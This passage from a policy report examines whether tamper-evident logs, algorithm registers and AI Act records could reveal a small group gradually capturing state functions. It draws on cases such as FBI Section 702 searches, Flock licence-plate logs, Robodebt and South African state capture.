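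| Level | Original log | After the alteration |
|---|---|---|
| Eight entries | 14, 83, **27**, 62, 95, 38, 64, 19 | 14, 83, **40**, 62, 95, 38, 64, 19 |
| Four pairs | 23, **15**, 51, 25 | 23, **54**, 51, 25 |
| Two halves | **74**, 28 | **47**, 28 |
| Root | **18** | **37** |

The alteration changes every hash from the third entry up to the root, so anyone who knows that the root should be 18 can tell that the log has changed.

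The tree also lets an agency prove that one entry is in the log without showing anyone the other seven. For the third entry, a reader who already has the root needs only three more hashes: 62, 23 and 28. She then checks the entry as follows:

1. She hashes the entry and gets 27.
2. She combines 27 with 62 and gets 15.
3. She combines 23 with 15 and gets 74.
4. She combines 74 with 28 and gets 18, which matches the root.

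Each additional hash doubles the number of entries such a proof can cover, so twenty hashes are enough for slightly more than a million (2²⁰).

The toy version would not stop a forger. It has only a hundred possible hashes, so he could keep rewording a false entry until its hash came out as 27. SHA-256, a widely used method, has 2²⁵⁶ possible hashes, far too many for this kind of guessing to work.

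A similar proof shows that entries have only been added to a log, not changed or removed. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, a technical specification by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, calls it a consistency proof. Suppose an outsider saved the root, 74, when the log had four entries. Once the log has eight, the agency gives the outsider one more hash, 28. Combining 74 and 28 gives 18, the new root, so the first four entries must be unchanged. For a log of a million entries, a consistency proof needs at most 21 hashes.

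### Who keeps the root?

This protection is worthless if only the agency has the root. Officials could alter the third entry, recalculate the three hashes above it and present 37 as the root. A computer could do this in a fraction of a second, and the forged log would be internally consistent. But if a court, an audit office or a newspaper had recorded the original root, 18, it could show that the log was forged.

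An outsider can hold the root without learning anything about the applicants, but a proof could reveal another entry. The proof for the third entry includes the hash of the fourth, so its recipient could guess what the fourth entry said, hash the guess and see if it matched. The agency can prevent this by adding a long random number to each entry before hashing it.

The protection begins only when the agency sends the root to an outside body. If the benefits department sends it to the audit office every midnight, whoever lowered the threshold at 22:47 has 73 minutes to rewrite the log. If the department sends it once a month, that person may have weeks.

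A root that doesn't match proves that someone tampered with the log, but it doesn't show who did it or what the original entry contained. To recover the entry, an investigator would need a copy that the agency could not reach. Full copies would include a lot of personal data, so governments have good reason to be careful about making them.

Agencies may also delete entries lawfully, as the EU AI Act often allows after six months. With a Merkle tree, an agency could delete an entry's text and keep its hash. Outsiders would still know that the entry had existed, and could check whether a copy that turned up later was genuine.

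### How Certificate Transparency works

Web browsers already rely on logs of this kind. A bank's website presents a certificate, a digital document in which a company or agency called a certificate authority vouches that the site is genuine. Browsers trust many authorities, and any of them can vouch for any site. In 2011 attackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and used its keys to issue hundreds of certificates. According to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), this attack motivated the creation of Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs of the certificates that authorities issue.

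According to the Certificate Transparency project, an authority sends a certificate's details to several logs before issuing it. Each log's operator immediately returns a signed promise to add the certificate, usually within 24 hours. Chrome and Safari require promises from at least two logs before they accept a certificate. Other organisations run monitors, which check that entries are only ever added to the logs and can alert website owners to certificates they did not request. *CTng* (Kong, James and colleagues, 2026) counts six organisations that operate logs and 13 that run monitors.

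Certificate authorities use the logs because browsers reject unlogged certificates. Government logs rarely have a similar means of enforcement. The system that pays housing benefit could reject any decision without a receipt from the log, but changes to the threshold don't pass through that system. To make sure those changes are logged, the program that applies the threshold would have to reject any new setting until an outside log had accepted it.

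Even for certificates, the protection has gaps. The browser checks only that a log's operator has promised to add the certificate, not that it has done so. *A hard look at Certificate Transparency* (Educated Guesswork, 2023) points out that a dishonest authority could use a false certificate without publishing it if two log operators helped. Chrome might discover the fraud afterwards, because it checks a small sample of these promises against Google's own records, but everyone then relies on Google to do the checking.

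A log's operator could also keep two versions and show them to different readers. In the benefit example, the department might give the audit office a log that includes the threshold change and give a court one that omits it. Each version would have its own root and pass every consistency check. The audit office and the court would discover the deception only if they compared roots.

The designers of Certificate Transparency expected browsers to compare roots with one another, a process called gossip. Gossip proved too complicated, and Kong and colleagues report that nobody has deployed it. Laurie and colleagues accept that users have to trust the operator of each log without such a mechanism.

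Two related proposals address this problem. One uses witnesses, outside organisations that countersign a root after checking that the log has only grown. transparency.dev's *Hardening Witnesses with Confidential Computing* (2025) explains that readers can use these signatures to protect themselves against being shown a different version of the log from other readers. In the other proposal, by Kong and colleagues, monitors check the logs together and jointly sign the results. Their prototype supports 32 monitors and still works if up to eight of them are corrupt. For a government log, this protection would depend heavily on who chose the monitors, because a minister who appointed all 32 could probably find more than eight who would cooperate.

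### Someone has to read the log

Readers of a public log can easily miss an entry, as the American internet company Cloudflare found. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian authority Fina issued twelve certificates without Cloudflare's permission for 1.1.1.1, the address of a Cloudflare service that helps devices find websites. All twelve appeared in the public logs, but Cloudflare learned of them only in September 2025, when outsiders reported them. Its staff also misjudged the first two reports.

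Cloudflare operates logs itself and runs a monitor that alerts its customers to suspicious certificates, yet it overlooked these entries for a year and a half. Its alerts did not work for certificates issued to numerical addresses, and it had too many certificates of its own to review by hand. Fina said it had issued the twelve certificates for internal testing, and Cloudflare found no evidence of misuse. An audit office with a few staff and the logs of a whole government would probably overlook more than an expert company with an obvious interest in the matter.

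Estonia lets citizens read some of these logs themselves. They can use the Data Tracker on the state's website to see which public bodies have viewed their personal data in participating databases, and when. They may notice a query that would look ordinary to an auditor among millions of others. For example, a woman who finds that the police looked her up on a day when she had no dealings with them can ask why.

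Estonia also protects the records themselves. Its agencies exchange data through X-Road, a shared system that signs and time-stamps their messages. Both agencies keep a record, so neither could hide a request without the other's help. Since 2012 some state registries have also used hash trees from the Estonian company Guardtime. The company publishes a top-level hash in printed newspapers, so a forger would have to replace every printed copy to change it.

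The Data Tracker does not cover every database, and the state can hide some queries, for example during a criminal investigation. It also shows only who viewed a person's data. Applicants would not have learned from it that someone had lowered the benefit check's threshold, because that change did not involve viewing anyone's file.

### Committing to a rule without publishing it

A log can help people find out what a system did, but they may also want to know that an agency applied the same rule to everyone. Publishing the rule can help people to game it, and Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017), in *Accountable Algorithms*, argue that even publishing a program's source code is not enough, because a taxpayer still can't tell whether the tax authority used that program in her case. They want agencies to design their systems so that they can prove four things:

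- The agency used the same rule for every decision.
- It fixed and recorded the rule before it knew whom the decisions would affect.
- The rule and the input data are enough to reproduce each decision.
- Nobody with an interest in the result controlled any random choices.

The last condition matters for systems such as the American lottery for immigrant visas, where a corrupt official could run the program thousands of times until a friend won, and then publish only the final run.

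One technique in the paper is a cryptographic commitment. In the benefit check, the department would take the rule "investigate if the score is above 0.70", add a long random number and publish the hash of both. The random number stops outsiders from finding the threshold by trying 0.60, 0.61 and so on. If a judge later wanted to check the rule, the department would show her both, and she would hash them herself. If the department had secretly changed the threshold to 0.55, her hash would not match the published one.

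The department could also use a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. The department could then prove to the public that each decision followed the rule in the commitment, while keeping the threshold secret.

Commitments would also help where a British department withholds a threshold from its public record. If the department had to publish a new commitment with every change, the public would see the date of the change but not the new threshold. A journalist could then ask why the threshold had changed three times in the month before an election. Changes would be harder to follow in a system that adjusts its own rule after every decision.

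Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that an agency can apply a bad rule consistently. For instance, it could commit to investigating everyone who donated to an opposition party, then prove that it made no exceptions. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* proposes going further by keeping both the records and the rules secret, while letting the public verify that the records comply with the rules and that nobody has back-dated them. This could help control officials who break secret rules, but it would not control the officials who write them.

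### How people behave when they know a system is recording them

Hashes protect a log entry only once it exists. Before then, people can change what they do or what they write down. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) examines such changes. Its title takes "capture" from the researcher Philip Agre, who in 1993 used the word for the way organisations rearrange work so that computers can track it, and does not refer to state capture.

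Chappidi and colleagues recruited 400 people with experience in software development through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. From these they chose 100 people, from 21 countries, who said they had worked with or managed algorithmic systems. The 100 answered multiple-choice questions about record-keeping in their organisations and could add comments.

Some 87% of respondents said that their organisation automatically recorded information about its system. Fifty-eight said that record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of these thought the changes were positive. Twenty-two said that employees had changed their behaviour, often by taking more care over documentation.

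But 23 said that employees had resisted or tried to evade the record-keeping. One described colleagues who changed large amounts of data to meet their performance targets and changed it back after the audit. A tamper-evident log of every change would have exposed this if the auditors had read the log as well as the current data. It would not help with subtler methods that Chappidi and colleagues list, such as choosing a favourable category for an event or avoiding activities that the system records.

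The survey is too small to show how common evasion is. Respondents were reporting on other people's behaviour, and most had no more than five years' experience. The sample covered many sectors, including commerce and finance, so the figures may not apply to government.

Who decides what to record matters more for gradual capture. In their comments, 48 respondents named management. A senior official who wants to hide something can specify a log that leaves it out, while a clerk has to work around the log.

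Detailed logs could even help a small group to take control. Of the organisations, 47% used records to monitor or improve staff performance, and one respondent mentioned an "Orwellian feeling". If a government logged every case in which an official overrode an AI system's recommendation, an auditor could use the log to see whether human judgement was disappearing, but a leader who demanded obedience could use it to find the officials who had resisted. The logs would then weaken ordinary officials' reluctance to carry out certain orders, which Forethought considers a very important check.

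### When the duty to log becomes weaker

In 2025 a whistleblower at a US federal agency alleged that access logs for its systems were missing. The agency said it had investigated and found no breach. A gap in a log is often hard to interpret, because either a cover-up or a technical fault can cause it.

Governments can also lawfully decide to record less. Britain's Data Protection Act 2018 requires the police and other law enforcement bodies to keep logs of when their staff consult or disclose personal data in automated systems. Until 2025, these logs had to show the justification, the date and time and, as far as possible, who was responsible. *Logging of law enforcement processing*, a section of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, removed the requirement to record a justification for both consultation and disclosure. The change took effect in August 2025, according to the law firm Stephenson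 Harwood's *Enhanced DUAA implementation tracker*.

There is a reasonable argument for the change. Typing a reason for every search takes time, and an officer who looks up a former girlfriend is unlikely to give that as the reason. The date, time and officer's identity are often enough to start an investigation.

But even a false reason can be useful evidence. If the officer writes "burglary inquiry", a supervisor can check whether there was a burglary and whether the officer was working on it. The reason also matters when many people are involved. Suppose a police unit looks up everyone who has helped to organise a demonstration. The log would still show who made the searches and when, and a Merkle tree could prove that nobody had altered it. But the unit would no longer have to record a separate reason for each search, so a reviewer would have much less to check.

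From August to October 2025 the data protection regulator, the ICO (2025), held closed consultations on its guidance about this change and two others, concerning consent and national security. It received 11 responses in total. Respondents included representatives of the police and investigatory services, so some of the bodies that must keep these logs commented on the guidance on how to keep them.

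## Have official records exposed misuse of state power before?

Nobody has yet documented a small group taking over a state's functions through AI, so registers and logs have not been tested against such a case. The nearest evidence comes from other misuses of state power. Records played a large part in exposing American police searches of licence-plate camera data, FBI searches of intercepted messages and a pattern of suspicious public contracts in Hungary. Victims, lawyers, journalists and people who leaked documents did the most to expose the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, Australia's Robodebt scheme and the capture of the South African state.

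### Licence-plate searches in the United States

The company Flock Safety supplies American police with cameras that use AI to record the plate, colour and make of passing vehicles. It has more than 40,000 cameras, according to Reason. Police departments can give one another access to their cameras, so an officer in Texas can look for a car in Illinois. The software prompts the officer for a reason, a case number or both, according to Techdirt, and logs the search.

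In May 2025, 404 Media's *ICE Taps into Nationwide AI-Enabled Camera Network, Data Shows* revealed that local police were searching Flock's cameras on behalf of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that carries out deportations, which had no contract with Flock. The evidence was a search log that activists had obtained from the police in Danville, Illinois, through a public records request, according to The Barbed Wire (2025). Security Systems News reported that the log contained more than 4,000 searches between June 2024 and May 2025 for which officers had typed reasons such as "immigration" or "ICE WARRANT".

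Danville's log listed searches by police all over the country, because their searches had included Danville's cameras, so reporters elsewhere could use it to investigate their local police. Atlanta Community Press Collective's *Flock Safety’s license plate readers used for immigration enforcement* (2025) identified five agencies around Atlanta, and The Barbed Wire found several in Texas. Refusing to release his own log would have done little to help a Georgia police chief hide these searches, because Danville, a small city in Illinois, also had the relevant entries.

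The oldest of these searches stayed hidden for about a year, and the most recent for a few weeks. Many were probably lawful. No general rule stops American police from helping ICE, but Illinois law forbids using licence-plate data for immigration enforcement, according to Reason.

Further logs from three police departments showed that the federal border agency had regularly searched more than 80,000 cameras, according to 404 Media's *CBP Had Access to More than 80,000 Flock AI Cameras Nationwide*. One of the departments had not realised it was sharing data with the agency. Flock paused its trials with federal agencies, and in August 2025 the Illinois secretary of state announced that an audit had found that the company broke state law. 404 Media also found that wildlife officers in Florida had run dozens of searches for ICE. Its *California Cops Investigate ‘Immigration Protest’ With AI-Camera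 System* reported that a Californian police department had mentioned an "immigration protest" in a search.

This is an unusually clear example of the third sign of capture, a change of purpose. Towns had bought the cameras to find stolen cars and missing people. A register entry with the usual fields could have described the cameras accurately both before and after the change.

Reporters found the searches by looking for words like "immigration" in the field where officers gave their reasons, so they would have missed an officer who typed "investigation". Officers clearly did not expect outsiders to read what they wrote. According to Techdirt, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, examined logs up to October 2025 and found that more than 80 agencies had used stereotyped language about Romani people in their searches, often without mentioning a suspected crime. After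 the publicity, some officers will presumably choose blander words. Still, the field was useful even when officers filled it in carelessly. Britain removed the equivalent field from its police logs in 2025.

### FBI searches of intercepted messages

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets American agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad without an individual warrant. The agencies also collect messages from Americans in touch with those foreigners. FBI staff may search the stored messages for an American's name, phone number or email address only if they have specific facts suggesting that the search will find foreign intelligence.

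The licence-plate log happened to have a useful field for reasons, but the FBI had to be forced to add one. *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (DOJ Office of the Inspector General, 2025) describes how this happened. Lawyers in the National Security Division of the US Department of Justice (DOJ), the FBI's parent department, check samples of the FBI's searches, and they noticed a rise in improper ones from about 2016. In 2018 the secret court that supervises Section 702 ruled that the FBI's practices violated the constitution. It also criticised the FBI for not requiring staff to explain why they were searching for an American, which the CIA and the National Security Agency already required.

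From 2019, FBI staff had to give a reason before they could see search results, but they could pick one from a menu. The court doubted that this produced real explanations, so in 2021 the FBI made staff write out the facts. Since 2023, they have had to do this before running the search.

The reviewers found that in 2020 and 2021, FBI staff had looked up people arrested during the protests of summer 2020, members of Congress, and more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. Searches like these could be evidence of the sixth sign, selective enforcement against opponents. But the reviewers mostly blamed software that searched the intercepted messages unless the user opted out, and misunderstandings of the rules. With a tool for searching many names at once, one bad decision could produce thousands of improper searches.

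The FISA court counted more than 278,000 improper FBI searches of an intelligence database, according to Lawfare's *FISA Court’s Section 702 Opinion and Memo, Explained*. The searches took place over several years, according to the news report *FBI misused intelligence database in 278,000 searches, court says*. The court wrote its opinion in April 2022, and the public first saw it, with passages removed, in May 2023. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) stressed in *Release of Two FISC Decisions Authorizing Novel Intelligence Collection* (2023) that the FBI had already changed its systems by then.

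The number of searches for Americans has since fallen dramatically. The inspector general gives the figures up to 2024, and Nextgov/FCW's *FBI queries of Americans’ data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* (2026) gives the latest one from an FBI letter to Congress:

| Year to November | FBI searches for Americans |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 852,894 |
| 2021 | 2,964,643 |
| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 57,094 |
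| 2024 | 5,518 |
| 2025 | 7,413 |

The total for 2021 was unusually high because of one investigation into foreign hackers. But the 96% drop the following year also came after the FBI changed the software so that users had to opt in to searching the intercepted messages, and required a lawyer's approval for large batches of searches. Congress added more rules in April 2024, including approval for every search for an American and an audit of every search labelled that way.

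The DOJ Office of the Inspector General reports that in the following year the National Security Division found 127 improper searches among 9,089, or 1.4%. Typing errors alone caused 37 of the improper searches to fail the legal test, and another 18 failed because staff lacked enough facts to justify the search. This is a real improvement, and it began because people outside the FBI read its records. Those readers had legal powers and the backing of a court, and about five years passed between the first warnings and the change in the software.

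### The searches that no one logged

In August 2024 the National Security Division learned of a filter in the FBI's main search system. It let users select a person from a list of everyone who had been in contact with a foreign target, and read that person's messages. This was legally a search, but the system did not record it as one, so nobody had to approve, justify or audit it. The division's lawyers have no access to the system, and find such features when they sit with FBI staff and watch them work.

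The FBI switched the filter off in early 2025 and later restored it with logging. The lawyers thought most of the searches were probably lawful, because the filter only narrowed a search that someone had already made, but they had no past records to check. Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics* therefore argues that the true totals for 2024 and 2025 are unknown. The article is part of a campaign for judicial warrants, but the official report supports it on this point.

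The supervising court ruled on such unlogged filters on 17 March 2026. Eight days later the government published ODNI's *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), a fact sheet that put the FBI's compliance at 98.9%. That figure covers only searches the FBI had identified as searches for Americans. IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance* reports that the law required the government to publish the ruling or a summary by 13 September, but that it had published neither by late October. EPIC, a privacy group, sued to obtain the ruling on 24 November. According to Homeland Security News Wire's opinion article *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, the CIA and the National Security Agency had also used unlogged filters.

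Publication was slow even before this dispute. ODNI's *29th Semiannual Assessment of Compliance with Procedures and Guidelines* (2025) covers June to November 2022 but did not become public until July 2025.

Some of the safeguards also look weaker than they did. The FBI's internal audit office had three employees and three contractors for its national security work, with more than a dozen posts vacant, and in 2025 the FBI abolished the post of the office's head. The deputy director must approve searches for politicians and journalists, and Congress had barred political appointees from giving that approval. In March 2025 Dan Bongino, who had not been a career FBI employee, became deputy director. The FBI said the ban did not apply to him because it had appointed him to a career post, and the inspector general found no violation. The FBI declined the inspector general's request to keep a record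 of the requests that deputy directors reject. A reader of the records could therefore see which politically sensitive searches went ahead, but not whether a new deputy director was refusing fewer of them.

Congress let Section 702 lapse on 12 June 2026. The surveillance continued because existing court approval remains valid until it expires, as KIOS's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026) explains. The lapse was only partly a punishment for misuse, as Democrats had also objected to the acting intelligence director.

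### Public contracts in Hungary

In *From Corruption to State Capture* (2016), Mihály Fazekas and István János Tóth looked directly for capture in publicly available records. They collected official announcements of Hungarian public contracts from 2009 to 2012. The announcements name the buyer and the winning company and describe how the buyer ran the competition.

The researchers scored contracts for corruption risk, based on warning signs such as a single bidder, a very short deadline or no public call for bids. They then drew a network in which each contract connected a public body to a supplier, and looked for clusters of organisations with high scores.

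The second step separates capture from ordinary corruption. If ten agencies each award one suspicious contract, these may be separate corrupt deals when the winners are unrelated, but if the same few companies win all ten, a single group may control what those agencies buy. Fazekas and Tóth also distinguished local capture, in which such clusters are isolated from one another, from global capture, in which they connect across the state. They found signs that the suspicious clusters became more centralised after Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, came to power in 2010.

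No single contract would have revealed this. However, the method measures risk, and a contract with one bidder may be honest. The study also appeared four years after the last contracts in its data, and Fidesz won the next elections. In December 2022 the European Union suspended about €6.3 billion of funding for Hungary, partly because of problems with public contracts. That decision had many causes and should not be credited to the study, but it came from a body that the Hungarian government did not control.

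### Scandals that came to light by other routes

The Dutch tax authorities stopped the childcare benefits of thousands of parents and demanded back years of payments, often over small mistakes or unfounded suspicions of fraud. Eva González Pérez, a lawyer whose husband ran a childminding agency, began challenging these decisions in 2014, after many of the agency's customers lost their benefits. The national ombudsman criticised the authorities in 2017. Journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws took up the story, and two MPs, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept demanding answers. A parliamentary inquiry published its report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"), in December 2020, and the government resigned a month later.

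The authorities had plenty of records, but outsiders could not use them. Some parents who asked for their own files received pages that officials had almost entirely blacked out. The data protection authority did not report until 2020 that an automated risk system had used nationality as an indicator. A 2017 internal memo in which a senior lawyer had advised compensating some of the parents also came to light that year. The documents helped establish what officials had known and how the system worked, but by then the parents had been complaining for years.

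Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, compared the income that people on benefits had reported to the welfare agency with their tax records. The tax records gave only a yearly total, so the program often divided it by 26 and assumed that people had earned the same amount every fortnight. For example, a student might earn A$13,000 in the first half of the year, then earn nothing and claim benefits in the second half. The program would assume that she had earned A$500 a fortnight all year and demand some of her benefits back.

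Recipients quickly noticed the problem. From late 2016 they complained to journalists and MPs and collected their stories on a website called #NotMyDebt. In 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled in several cases that the calculation did not prove a debt. The government did not appeal, but it kept using the method. The tribunal did not normally publish such decisions, so most other recipients could not learn of them. The government did not concede that the method was unlawful until November 2019, in a court case Victoria Legal Aid brought for a recipient named Deanna Amato.

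A royal commission later obtained the internal documents. It reported in 2023 that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that the method was inconsistent with the law. It also found that officials had misled the ombudsman, whose 2017 investigation did not stop the scheme. An overseer who depends on an agency to select the evidence may give the public false reassurance.

South Africa is the clearest case of capture. The Guptas, a business family close to President Jacob Zuma, gained influence over ministerial appointments and contracts at state companies. In March 2016 the deputy finance minister, Mcebisi Jonas, said the family had offered him the post of finance minister. Thuli Madonsela, the Public Protector (a kind of ombudsman), investigated and published her report, *State of Capture*, that November. In 2017 journalists published a huge collection of leaked emails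 from the Guptas' companies. Zuma resigned in February 2018. A judicial commission under Raymond Zondo spent the next four years taking evidence and tracing payments. It linked about 57 billion rand of public spending to state capture.

Good records had existed outside the Guptas' control long before the commission began. South Africa's Financial Intelligence Centre collects banks' reports of suspicious payments. In October 2016 the finance minister, Pravin Gordhan, gave a court a list of 72 such reports about the family and its companies, involving 6.8 billion rand and going back to 2012. The same month, the national prosecutor announced fraud charges against Gordhan, then dropped them within weeks.

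### Four features that made a difference

The cases suggest four features that help a record to expose misuse:

- It covers single transactions, such as one search or one contract.
- Someone outside the group whose conduct it describes holds it or a copy.
- It has a motivated reader, someone with their own reason to look.
- A body that the group does not control can act on the findings.

| Case | Single transactions | Outside custody | Motivated reader | Body able to act |
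|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence-plate searches | Yes, with reasons | Yes, in many police departments | Activists and journalists | State officials, in some states |
| FBI searches | Yes, except for the filter | No, but Justice Department lawyers had access | Justice Department lawyers | A court and Congress |
| Hungarian contracts | Yes | Yes, published | Researchers | None at home; the EU, later |
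| Dutch benefits | Yes, in closed files | No | Parents, a lawyer, journalists, MPs | Parliament, after years |
| Robodebt | Yes, in closed files | Only the recipients' own letters | Recipients and legal aid lawyers | A court, after four years |
| South Africa | Yes, in bank reports and emails | Yes, at the banks | A few officials, later journalists | The Public Protector; prosecutors did not act |

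Who held the records explains more of the difference than whether single transactions were recorded, since all six governments had such records somewhere. In the Netherlands and Australia, determined readers were at work from early on, but they had to reconstruct each system from individual letters and decisions, while the agency kept the data that would have revealed the pattern. By contrast, the activists who obtained the Danville log could see the pattern in a single list.

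The FBI is an exception, since it kept its own records and they still revealed the misuse. Justice Department lawyers could demand access to the records and had to report violations to a court. This oversight can substitute for outside custody of the records only while the lawyers want to find problems, and both they and the FBI answer to the attorney general.

In South Africa and Hungary, outsiders held and read the records, but no domestic body would act on them in time. More detailed records would have made little difference. South Africa's records had a powerful effect once a commission with legal authority could use them, after the president had left office.

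The cases in the table also differ in whether the victims could tell that something had happened to them. A parent who receives a demand for €20,000 knows, but a driver whose car the police have looked up does not, and neither does a campaign donor whose name the FBI has searched for. American drivers have no equivalent of Estonia's Data Tracker to tell them. In the two cases where logs did the most to expose misuse, the people affected had almost no chance of noticing it themselves. If a gradual capture begins with surveillance, or with small changes to who gets investigated, it would resemble these two cases more than Robodebt.

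### What about captures that nobody found?

The list includes only misuse that was eventually exposed. A ruling group that successfully used AI against its opponents and kept the evidence out of the logs would leave nothing to study. The six cases therefore can't show how often records reveal misuse, and the three successes don't mean that they usually do. Six cases are also too few to show which of the four features matters most, especially since the countries differed in other ways, such as how free the press was.

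This objection applies less to comparisons within one organisation. The FBI's filter and its ordinary searches involved the same staff, messages and reviewers. The reviewers could say that 127 of the ordinary searches in the year after April 2024 were improper and explain why, but they could not give even a rough number for the filter. The main difference was that the system had logged the ordinary searches but not those made with the filter.

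Random checks can also find misuse that nobody has reported. FBI staff decide for themselves whether to label a search as being for an American, and a false label would let them avoid the stricter rules for those searches. In 2021 reviewers found more than 60,000 searches with the wrong label, over 90% of them searches for Americans that were not labelled as such. After the 2024 reform they examined 10,667 searches labelled as being for foreigners, from 18 field offices and one headquarters division, and found that 64 were really for Americans. This gives some idea of how many searches for Americans had been mislabelled. The reviewers could not check the filter in this way because they had nothing to sample.

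## Would these records reveal a gradual capture of state functions?

These records probably would not reveal a gradual capture of state functions by themselves. An outsider who followed the public registers for several years might notice that a system had acquired a new purpose, or that one supplier was winning more and more of the work. But they would learn almost nothing about who controls the systems or whom officials use them against. The logs that the EU AI Act will require could contain evidence of both, but the public will have no right to read them, and agencies may often delete them after six months.

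### The six signs, record by record

The table below assumes the best case, in which a system is in scope, the agency describes it honestly and keeps the entry up to date, and someone compares the entries or logs over three years. "Shown" means that person would see the change without other documents. "Partly shown" means they would see it only in some cases, or only if the agency recorded more than the rules require. The verdicts are judgements based on the records' fields and the legal duties, because nobody has tested these records on a real case of capture. The AI Act's logging rules apply only from December 2027.

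| Sign | City and Dutch national registers | ATRS | AI Act database | AI Act logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human decision-makers disappear | Partly shown: entries describe human involvement, without figures | Partly shown: records describe human review, but not how often it happens | Partly shown: the summary of the rights assessment may mention oversight | Partly shown: only biometric systems must be able to log who checked a result |
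| Fewer people can change a system | Not shown: no field covers this | Not shown: the fields cover access to data, not to settings | Not shown: entries name organisations, not account holders | Partly shown: a log may record who changed a setting, but need not |
| A system gets a new purpose | Partly shown: entries state a purpose, but Helsinki's have no history | Shown: records state a purpose, and GOV.UK keeps dated versions | Partly shown: a new entry is necessary only if the new use is also high-risk | Partly shown: logs should help to identify a new purpose, but need not give reasons for each use |
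| Agencies join their data | Partly shown: entries list datasets, but not every link between agencies | Partly shown: records list datasets and sharing agreements, but matching programs need no record | Partly shown: the summary of the data protection assessment may mention new sources | Partly shown: only biometric systems must be able to log which database they searched |
| The state depends on one supplier | Shown: entries name suppliers, so a reader can count them | Shown: records name the supplier and its role | Shown: each authority's entry links to the provider's | Not shown: a log covers one system, not the state's contracts |
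| Enforcement or benefits become selective | Not shown: entries contain no results by political group | Not shown: bias tests cover groups such as the sexes, not political opponents | Not shown: entries contain no outcomes | Partly shown: a log may contain each outcome, but not people's politics |

Only four of the 24 verdicts are "shown", and three of those concern suppliers. Selective enforcement and control by fewer people come closest to capture itself, and only the logs contain any evidence of them. The agency or its supplier keeps the logs, so the public can read only the less revealing records.

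The records also reveal less about dependence on suppliers than they seem to. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard v2.1* (2021) included fields for a supplier's company number, its role and how it won the contract. A reader could use the number to identify a company that trades under several names. But counting contracts shows how much the state buys from a company, not how hard it would be to stop buying from it. Ten tools from ten companies might also all run on a single language model from another company. The Responsible Tech Adoption Unit advises departments to describe such chains of suppliers, but doesn't require it.

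The British records are useful for spotting changes of purpose because the template asks what a tool is for and what it is not for. Suppose the record for the invented housing benefit check said that the tool was not designed for police work, and that this line later disappeared. Anyone comparing the two versions would have reason to ask whether the tool was now being used for police work.

The register can reveal a gradual change only if its entries are worded precisely. An Amsterdam entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register gives a general overview of several kinds of image recognition, including one that detects waste. If the city began to recognise something more sensitive, the overview might change by only a few words. The register's search results show when an entry last changed, but not what changed. Agencies have a better history of their own wording, because the web form saves a draft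 each time and lets them restore earlier versions, according to the Algorithm Register.

A reader could mistake a loss of control for good security. In the British guidance, the fictional council that allocates school places lists unauthorised access as a risk and reassures readers that only a small number of users can access the tool directly. If that number fell from twelve to two, the statement would still be true, and the tool might seem safer.

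Selective enforcement is difficult to find even in a complete log. An auditor would need to know who belongs to an opposition party to learn whether a benefits office investigates its members more often. If the state gave auditors a list of members, that list would also be valuable to anyone trying to capture the state. The auditor could instead compare districts that vote differently, but poverty or housing costs might explain any difference. The FBI's searches for 19,000 donors to one campaign were an unusually conspicuous case.

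### Five links in a chain

The table leaves out most of what can go wrong. A reader can spot a sign of capture in a public register only if five things all happen. The chances below are invented to show the arithmetic, and nobody has measured the real ones.

| Link | Chance | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| The system is in scope | 0.5 | 50% |
| The agency registers it | 0.6 | 30% |
| The entry describes the relevant feature | 0.3 | 9% |
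| The agency updates the entry when that feature changes | 0.5 | 4.5% |
| Someone reads the entry and notices | 0.3 | 1.35% |

The chance of detection is about 1.4%, or one in 74, although no single link seems bound to fail. Perfecting one link would not help much. If someone read every entry carefully, the chance would rise only to 4.5%. For an even chance of detection, each of the five links would need to hold about 87% of the time.

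Records can be missing without any bad intentions. British police systems are outside the scope of the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) because policing is operationally independent of the government, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Response* to a freedom of information request. A department that is covered can either publish a record or show how it plans to publish one, according to the UK government's *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS*.

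Software can also hinder registration. Hermiq, a program that can publish algorithm descriptions, does so only for systems that are high-risk under the AI Act. According to its documentation, an algorithm may count as "impactful" under Dutch policy without being high-risk, so a municipality would have to publish that entry some other way.

Blank fields in a register can make a gradual capture harder to detect. Among ten entries in the Dutch Algorithm Register that agencies last changed between 7 and 16 April 2026, seven had a blank field for impact assessments. One of the seven was for a high-risk system that matches candidates to jobs. Ten entries are too few to represent the whole register, but these fields were still blank after agencies had edited the entries.

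Assuming that every system is equally likely to be registered overstates what the register would reveal when the captor, the small group taking control, chooses what to register. Suppose a government registers 60 of its 100 systems, and five of the 100 matter to the captor. If the 40 missing systems were left out by chance, about three of the five would be in the register. If the captor chose which ones to leave out, none of the five would be. Coverage is 60% in both cases, so a researcher could not tell them apart by measuring coverage, even if she measured it perfectly.

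The captor can also influence several links at once, because the agency's own staff register a system, describe it and update its entry. If the captor reduced the chance of each of these steps to 0.1, the overall chance would fall from 1.35% to 0.015%, or about one in 6,700.

A capture would probably involve many systems, which would give outsiders more chances to catch one. With 20 systems, each with an independent 1.35% chance of detection, the chance of catching at least one would be about 24%. But if one minister's office decided what to say about all 20, the chances would hardly be independent. Finding one suspicious system would also prove little by itself.

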